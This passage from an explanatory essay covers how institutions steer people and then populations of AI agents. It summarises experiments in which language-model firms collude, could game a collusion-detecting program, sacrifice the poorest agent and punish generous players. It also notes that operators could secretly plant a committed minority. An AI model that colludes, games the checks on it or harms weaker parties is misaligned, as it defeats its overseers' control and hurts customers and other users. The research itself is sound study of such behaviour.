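Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, concluded that stable communities shielded from outside forces had sustained resources for centuries, but that communities often failed to do so when conditions changed rapidly. Size is a separate problem. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, counted large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage.

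The design principles suggest why. Fishers can keep outsiders away from a bay, but no country can keep a polluter from using the atmosphere. Villagers can talk every week and see who takes too much water. Billions of people can't, so they have to rely on governments. Those governments disagree about who should pay, and no higher authority can punish the ones that cheat.

Even so, governments have solved one global problem by agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries have since phased out about 99% of them. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes became available. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Carbon dioxide comes from far more sources, and giving up fossil fuels costs much more, so the same approach may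 not work for climate change.

### Minorities that overturn conventions

Rules and prices change what people gain or lose from a choice. A convention, such as which side of the pavement to walk on, holds because people expect others to follow it, so changing those expectations is enough to change the convention.

In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people this takes. Ten online groups of 20 to 30 people played the naming game with photographs of faces. Players earned money when they gave a face the same name as their partner did, and lost money when they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name.

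The researchers then added to each group a committed minority, varying in size, who always used a new name. When the minority made up less than about 25% of the group, few other members changed and the old name survived. At 25% or more, most or all of the others adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment shows a tipping point in groups of real people, close to where the researchers' model had predicted it. But 25% is not a general law. The model assumes that people choose the name they have encountered most often recently, and the predicted tipping point changes with how many encounters they remember. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas a minority that wants people to give up meat or pay more tax has to overcome their tastes and interests as well as their expectations.

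### Telling people what others think

Sometimes most people already want a change but don't realize how many others do too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this among 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. About 32% of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the other men. A few months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. But the information could not create jobs, and the difference in how many wives had a job outside the home was small enough to be due to chance.

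The same kind of message can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. In a Californian experiment, researchers told households how much electricity their neighbours used. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the low users' message, to show approval, stopped their increase. Because the first message moved the two groups in opposite directions, an electricity company that looked only at average use might have concluded that it had little effect.

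People may also do less when they hear that others will do more. Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked Hong Kong students whether they planned to join a democracy march in 2016, then told some of them how many fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, seemingly because they felt less needed.

Anyone who plans to publish what others are doing first needs to know whether people want to match it or can leave the job to others. A person picking a name wants to match what others pick. A person deciding whether to join a march may want company but may also prefer to stay home and let others march, and it is hard to know in advance which motive will matter more.

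### What planners don't know

A government could give people orders instead of persuading them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that a central planner would lack the necessary information. Much of what matters in an economy is local and temporary, such as which lorry is half empty today or which machine is about to break. The people on the spot know these things, but they can't put them all into a report, and many would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

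Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, tin becomes more expensive if a mine closes or if someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin, and they don't need to know why the price rose.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 shows how badly a plan can fail without such knowledge. Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 to 45 million. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that, unusually, more people died in places that produced more food per person. They traced much of this to how the government decided the amount of grain to take from each rural region, which it based on the expected harvest and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

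A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two villages of equal size each need 200 kilograms of grain per person. The planner expects one to harvest 220 kilograms per person and the other 400, so it orders them to deliver 20 and 200. Both harvests then turn out a fifth smaller than forecast.

| | Poorer village | Richer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 220 | 400 |
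| Fixed quota | 20 | 200 |
| Actual harvest | 176 | 320 |
| Left to eat | 156 | 120 |

The village with the better land goes hungrier. If the planner had asked for the same shares of whatever each village actually harvested, both would have kept 160. That is still too little, but the richer village would have had a third more to eat than it did. In China, local officials made things worse by exaggerating their harvests to please their superiors, so the planners lacked the figures they needed.

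Central direction works much better when the planner needs to know little. At 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, all traffic in Sweden moved from the left side of the road to the right. The government only had to choose a side and make sure everyone knew the date, because each driver wanted to be on the same side as the rest. It didn't need to know where anyone was going. No driver could have started the change alone, and a committed minority that switched early would have caused many accidents.

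Hayek's argument is therefore strongest against plans that depend on many changing local facts. Prices, however, leave out harms that nobody pays for, such as the smoke from the bakers' ovens.

### People who adapt to the policy

Even a planner with excellent records may predict a policy's effects badly, because the policy can change how people behave. Robert Lucas set out this problem, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976, with inflation as his main example.

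Suppose employers and workers agree on wages at the start of the year, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap compared with what firms can charge, and they hire more people. With invented numbers,

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation),

all in percentage points. For many years people expect inflation of 2%, and the actual figure varies between 0% and 4%. An economist who studies the records will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment.

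The government decides to hold inflation at 6%, expecting unemployment to fall from 6% to 4%, and in the first year it does. But people then come to expect 6% inflation and agree on higher wages, so the difference between actual and expected inflation returns to zero. Unemployment goes back to 6%, and inflation is now three times its old average.

The records were accurate, but they described people who expected 2% inflation, and the policy changed what people expected. The critique shows that it is unsafe to assume past behaviour will continue when a policy changes the reasons for it. It does not rule out predicting a policy's effect, since an economist who understood how people form expectations could have predicted this result.

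The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in 1975. Governments often steer by something easy to measure because it has moved together with something they care about. Goodhart's law is that such a link tends to break once a government relies on it for control.

Stockholm's congestion charge, for example, exempted cars that could run on fuels other than petrol or diesel, to encourage cleaner vehicles. These cars' share of traffic rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of the exemption. But as Eliasson explains, the exemption applied whatever fuel the owner used. Many of the cars could also run on petrol, so the benefit to the environment was much less certain than the rise in their share of traffic. Sweden later ended the exemption and used fuel consumption to define green cars in other policies.

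### Steering without a forecast

China's grain quotas required an accurate harvest forecast, whereas a fixed share of the harvest would have risen and fallen with it. The same difference appears in Braess's network if the planners don't know how many drivers there will be. They can close the new road, leave it open without a toll, or charge each driver for the delay they cause. The table shows the average journey time in minutes.

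| Drivers | New road closed | Open and free | Open, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 56.3 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 64.7 |

Closing the road is almost the best choice when there are 4,000 drivers but a bad one when there are 2,000, and the opposite is true of leaving it open without a charge. The charge does at least as well as either in every row, as long as the drivers get the money back. To set the charge, planners have to measure how much one more car slows the traffic, but they don't have to forecast how many people will drive or which routes they will take.

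The charge still depends on the prediction that drivers will avoid what costs them more. Predicting the effect of such a change is much easier than forecasting traffic exactly. But Haifa shows that such a prediction can be wrong, so a rule that works for many possible behaviours may not work for all of them.

Another way to manage without a good forecast is to try a policy, watch what happens and be ready to stop. Stockholm did this when it ran its congestion charge as a seven-month trial and then held a referendum. Just before the trial, 34% of residents expected to vote for a permanent charge. In the referendum 53% did, and by late 2013 support had reached 72%. Residents had seen the roads with and without the charge, so they did not have to rely on experts' predictions about traffic.

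The campaign against smallpox also changed its strategy because of what its workers learned. At first the plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone in the affected countries. In late 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine and used what it had to vaccinate people around each known case. The outbreaks there stopped long before the team could have vaccinated everyone. The World Health Organization adopted the method widely, and the last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. The campaign had a central goal and central funding, but it relied on local workers to find cases.

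Feedback of this kind needs results that appear quickly and that people report honestly. Traffic responded to Stockholm's charge within days. Carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the climate for centuries, so a government that waits to see the full damage will respond far too late. China's officials hid the bad news that might have led the government to change its policy sooner.

It also helps if stopping the policy undoes its effects. When Stockholm suspended its charge, most of the traffic came back. If a day-care manager in Haifa had tried the fine, seen it fail and cancelled it, she would still have had more than twice as many late parents as before the fine. Trying it at one centre first would have limited the harm to that centre instead of all six.

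## What can steer a population of AI agents?

AI agents are in some ways easier to steer than people. An operator can save a copy of the population, try a fine, and return to the saved copy if the fine fails. A day-care manager whose fine made parents arrive later can't go back to the week before it. The operator can also rewrite the agents' instructions, which no government can do to its citizens. But safety instructions, punishment and mixing different models have each failed in some experiments.

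### Telling every agent to behave well

The easiest way to change how AI agents behave is to add a paragraph to their instructions. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (the term for harm that a treatment causes), the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) tested whether this makes groups safer. In each of 1,584 simulations, run across 16 languages, ten agents played people spending a week in a residential facility. Over 15 turns, the pressure on them grew from social friction to sexual coercion and punishment for anyone who resisted. Some agents had an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure.

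Fukui gave each group a score for "collective pathology":

score = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech.

A program counted private thoughts by searching for text in brackets or between asterisks, and the other two by searching for words on a list. Fukui then converted each count into standard deviations from an average so that the three could be added.

In the first study, which used Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the average score in English from 1.27 to −1.22. In Japanese it raised the score from −0.52 to 1.00, and Fukui calls this rise "alignment backfire." The proposed explanation is that about 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, which leaves the coercion unchallenged. In English only 41% did, and agents more often defended a particular person.

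The score fell in eight of the 16 languages and rose in the other eight. But some of the rises were tiny, and Fukui found no statistically significant trend when analysing the eight languages where it rose together. For those languages, the study is better evidence that the instruction failed to help than that it did harm.

The score is also a weak measure of harm. In the 16-language study, about 6 more private thoughts in brackets, out of the 150 remarks that a group made, raised the score as much as about 94 more matches with the list of sexual words, because each increase was one standard deviation. Private thoughts also explain the split between languages, because the two sets of languages did not differ significantly in how the instruction changed sexual content or protective speech. These thoughts harm nobody, and an agent that writes them may be hesitating to go along. When the scenario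 turned to forced intimacy, 74% of the Japanese-speaking agents with the instruction refused, compared with 37% of the English-speaking ones, although the Japanese groups had the worse trend.

The instruction was always in English, even when the agents spoke another language, and Fukui accepts that this mismatch might explain the Japanese result. The instruction did not backfire in Japanese with two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In English the score fell with all three models, though Qwen's drop could be due to chance. Developers have good reason to test safety instructions in every language their agents will use, but the study doesn't establish that such instructions make groups more dangerous in half of them.

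### A public ladder of fines

An instruction carries no penalty for an agent that ignores it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that carried penalties in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI firms could each make the same two goods. They could not talk to each other, but both could charge more if each left one good to the other.

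The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to each firm's prompt. In the third, a program checked the public record for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one good, and applied published sanctions. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and ended with a temporary ban from the market. Firms that went back to competing could return to good standing.

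The sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 300 and the program has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must cost the firm at least 600. A selfish firm that understands this will compete, so the rule doesn't depend on the firm having good values.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
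| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more under it.

The fall in collusion may overstate the benefit to customers. The program fined firms for specialisation and market concentration, which the researchers also used to score collusion. A firm might learn to make just enough of each good to avoid a fine while keeping total output low, an example of Goodhart's law. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this kind of gaming among the risks they have yet to test. The threat of sanctions alone was not enough, since the program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

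Written bans sometimes work. In the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. The difference may be that an agent can easily tell when it is charging too much, but may see nothing wrong with specialising in one good.

### When agents punish one another

A program with fixed rules decided whom to fine in the Cournot market. Ostrom's students did well by fining one another, so perhaps agents could do the same.

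In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

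The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study.

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

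Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but they hardly ever punished anyone. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions but earned only 41.5 tokens a round. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished, and 52 if everybody had contributed everything. So agents that join an institution won't necessarily use it well. Because the agents chose their own group, the results can't show whether sanctions made the Llama agents cooperate or whether agents that already cooperated preferred having them.

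Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. This difference has faded with newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently refuse to cooperate in one-off games of this kind, with or without extended reasoning.

Agents can also punish the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. Punishment did not raise cooperation at any model size, and agents that contributed more were punished more. People in some cities also punish generous players, perhaps in revenge. Revenge can't explain the agents' behaviour, because the models with the strongest pattern showed it in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Agents may therefore respond sensibly to penalties from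 a fixed program and still be bad at deciding whom to penalise.

### One sentence in a rule

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) changed only one rule and kept the agents and their task the same. Three agents with different amounts of money had to raise a certain sum together. If they fell short, the rule determined which of them the game would eliminate. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

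| What happens if the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the last round, then all are eliminated | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent is eliminated | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agents vote on whom to eliminate | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent is eliminated | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent is eliminated | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen correctly concludes that no rule is a safe default, though the rule in the first row was the safest for six of the seven models.

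The rule that eliminated the poorest agent gave the others a reason to sacrifice it. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6, and need to raise 10. The two richer agents could pay the whole sum immediately, but they could also give nothing in the first round, let the game eliminate the poorest agent, and pay later. GPT-5.1 agents did this kind of thing much more often when they were told that the poorest agent would bear the loss. That agent's elimination rate was then 81%, compared with 22% when the victim was left anonymous, though the payoffs were identical. In repeated games, hiding the victim's identity gave only temporary protection, because the agents worked out the rule from who disappeared.

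### Agreements, reputations and mixed company

Ann and Ben could solve their problem at the concert with a contract. If only one of them stands, that person must give the other 2 points. Whether Ben sits or stands, Ann then gets 3 points by sitting and 2 by standing, so she sits, and Ben sits for the same reason.

Ann and Ben could also use a mediator, which chooses for anyone who lets it. It announces that if both let it choose, both will sit, and if only Ann does, she will stand. Ann then loses nothing by letting it choose, because it won't leave her sitting behind Ben while he stands.

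Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation, using six models and four games. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play worked much less well when agents kept meeting new partners. They also simulated a society in which the models that earned the most became more common. This selection increased cooperation when the mechanisms were in place, which is encouraging because companies will tend to keep agents that make money.

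Contracts need someone to enforce payment, and agents have to agree on the terms first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal, as they often are in business.

Letting agents choose their partners can increase cooperation without a contract. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in a public goods game rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents had reputations and could cut their links to those who didn't contribute.

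Telling agents that they are alike may even be enough to make them cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers gave agents in a prisoner's dilemma a score for how similar the other agent was. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. One line of reasoning would produce a switch in that range. If Ann thinks Ben has a probability *q* of making the same choice as she does, she expects 1 + 2*q* from sitting and 4 − 2*q* from standing, so sitting is better when *q* is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since Ann's choice doesn't cause Ben's. In practice, a designer would also worry that a selfish agent could gain by faking a high score, and that an honest score could help sellers collude.

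Diversity, a popular remedy for agents that all act alike, helps with some problems but not others. Giving commuting agents different information kept them from crowding onto one road. In the Cournot market, pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs, with average scores of 3.2 and 3.0 when there were no rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes choosing the reviewers of AI research from different owners and model families, and recording each verdict before the reviewers see one another's. Mixing reviewers should help because copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors, though models from different companies also share many mistakes.

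There is less evidence on group size and on which agents should see which others. Larger groups depend less on chance but may get stuck more easily. Limiting what agents see may help a group recover from an attack, but no experiment described so far has tested this in isolation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) proposes using forums for AI agents, such as Moltbook, to study how rules affect the norms that agents develop, but this is not yet a proven way to steer them.

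### Rehearsal and its limits

Törnberg proposes routinely testing rules for AI agents by running matched populations under different rules. Governments can rarely test laws this way because they don't have identical countries to compare. One place to try it is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents. Törnberg suggests, for example, requiring agents' owners to earn credits by reviewing other work before they submit their own. An experiment could show whether this requirement produces careful reviews or just many reviews.

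Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues already worked this way. They tried a few sets of rules in a small number of runs, tested the best ones on a second family of models, and fixed their choice before starting the main experiment. Their program also recorded the reason for every sanction, so anyone could later check it against the published rules. Magistrali and Shani copied a population and attacked only one of the copies, which gives an equally clean comparison.

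Outside a simulation, going back to a saved copy restores only the agents. It doesn't recover money they have spent or messages they have sent.

Sanctions are also harder to apply to agents than to people. A firm suspended for five rounds loses five rounds of profit only if its owner can't bring in a copy under another name. Törnberg points out that copying and changing identities weaken both reputations and punishments, and therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable person or organisation behind it.

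Speed is another difficulty. In the Cournot market, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round. Agents that send 30 requests a second, as some did in Anthropic's job queue, would get through five rounds in a sixth of a second. That is too fast for a human supervisor to react, though a program could.

Agents may also all react to a new rule in the same way. When a tax is badly designed, a few people usually find the loophole first, which gives the government some time to close it, but copies of one model may all find it on the same day. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* warns that incentives lose their effect as participants adapt, so institutions have to keep changing.

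In these experiments, the researchers controlled everything, and could fine a firm or set its output to zero. That may be the biggest difference from the outside world, where agents on the internet have many owners in many countries and no single authority governs them all. A marketplace can set rules for the agents that trade on it because it can refuse to let them in, but it has no such power over agents that meet elsewhere.

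### Better agents or better institutions?

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for working on the agents themselves. It proves that when contracts can't distinguish every situation that matters, there is some loss of welfare that no common set of rules can remove.

In an invented example, an agent can save its owner 1 by deleting old files. Usually this harms nobody, but occasionally the files contain another user's work, worth 50. Suppose the rules must treat both cases the same. If they allow deletion, the other user sometimes loses 50 so that the owner can save 1. If they forbid it, the owner usually misses out on 1 even though deletion would have been harmless. An agent that can see the difference, and gives even a little weight to the other user's loss, deletes the files only when that harms nobody. Huang and colleagues show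 that agents with this kind of concern for others can close a gap that rules leave open. Such agents would also behave well where nobody enforces any rules.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues that agents increasingly share tools, computing power and other limited resources, so they face the old problems of free-riding and overuse. Training a model to respond well to people doesn't solve these problems. The paper calls for researchers to test a model together with the institution it will work in. It also argues that sanctions work only as part of an institution that makes them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

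Tewolde and colleagues add that teaching agents to be kind helps only if developers and users choose to do it. A single owner who wants an advantage can deploy a selfish agent among the kind ones. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also think one public set of rules is easier to check than the hidden workings of many models.

Huang and Jin co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is mainly about what each kind of work can achieve. Rules look more promising where an authority can observe the harm and exclude offenders, as in a marketplace. Where it can't do both, much depends on how the agents behave unprompted. Chen's results also suggest that the two kinds of work must be done together, because the same rule was the safest for one model and the most dangerous for another. A marketplace might therefore need to retest its rules whenever its traders switch to a new model.

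### Who sets the rules, and who answers for the result

Ostrom found that lasting institutions let the people affected by their rules help change them. With AI agents, most of the people affected are not participants. Törnberg would let agents decide how to pursue a goal, but would have people set the goals and acceptable risks and answer to those affected. In their position paper, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly say that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions as long as they bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design those institutions themselves.

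It still matters who votes on the rules. If only the owners of the selling agents in a market voted, they might well allow collusion, so their customers would need a vote too.

Courts face a related problem when agents from several developers cause harm together. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Srinivasan (2026) argues that when several agents are involved, courts would also need a record of each handover between agents, a way to trace each agent to its developer, and a rule for assigning liability. The rule could hold each developer liable for the whole loss, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible.

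In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) proved that, in their model, no way of dividing blame among people and AI agents can meet four requirements once the agents are independent enough and people and agents react to one another in a loop. Each person or agent must answer only for what they helped to cause, and only as far as they could have foreseen it. At least one of them must bear a substantial share of the blame, and the shares must cover the whole outcome.

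In a simplified example, a hospital's AI agents reassign a ventilator and a patient dies. If the doctor could have foreseen 30% of the risk and the developer 40%, then 30% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In this model, more monitoring would solve this only if it also made the agents less independent. But a society can drop one of the theorem's requirements. The law already makes some people pay for harm they could not foresee, and it can hold several parties jointly liable, so that the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. People can therefore still be held responsible despite the theorem, but it gives societies a reason to decide in advance who will pay.

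Anyone who can steer a population of agents towards a good outcome can usually steer it towards a bad one. A program that fines firms for colluding could just as easily fine them for competing. Whoever runs a system could also secretly add a committed minority, like those that shifted the groups in De Marzo and colleagues' study to a new opinion.

Törnberg proposes that institutions for AI agents record their decisions, explain them and allow independent appeals. These safeguards can fail too. The judges of an appeal may share the original decision-maker's biases. A public record would show whether a market's fines followed its published rules, but not whether those rules were fair, since a cartel could keep an equally accurate record.
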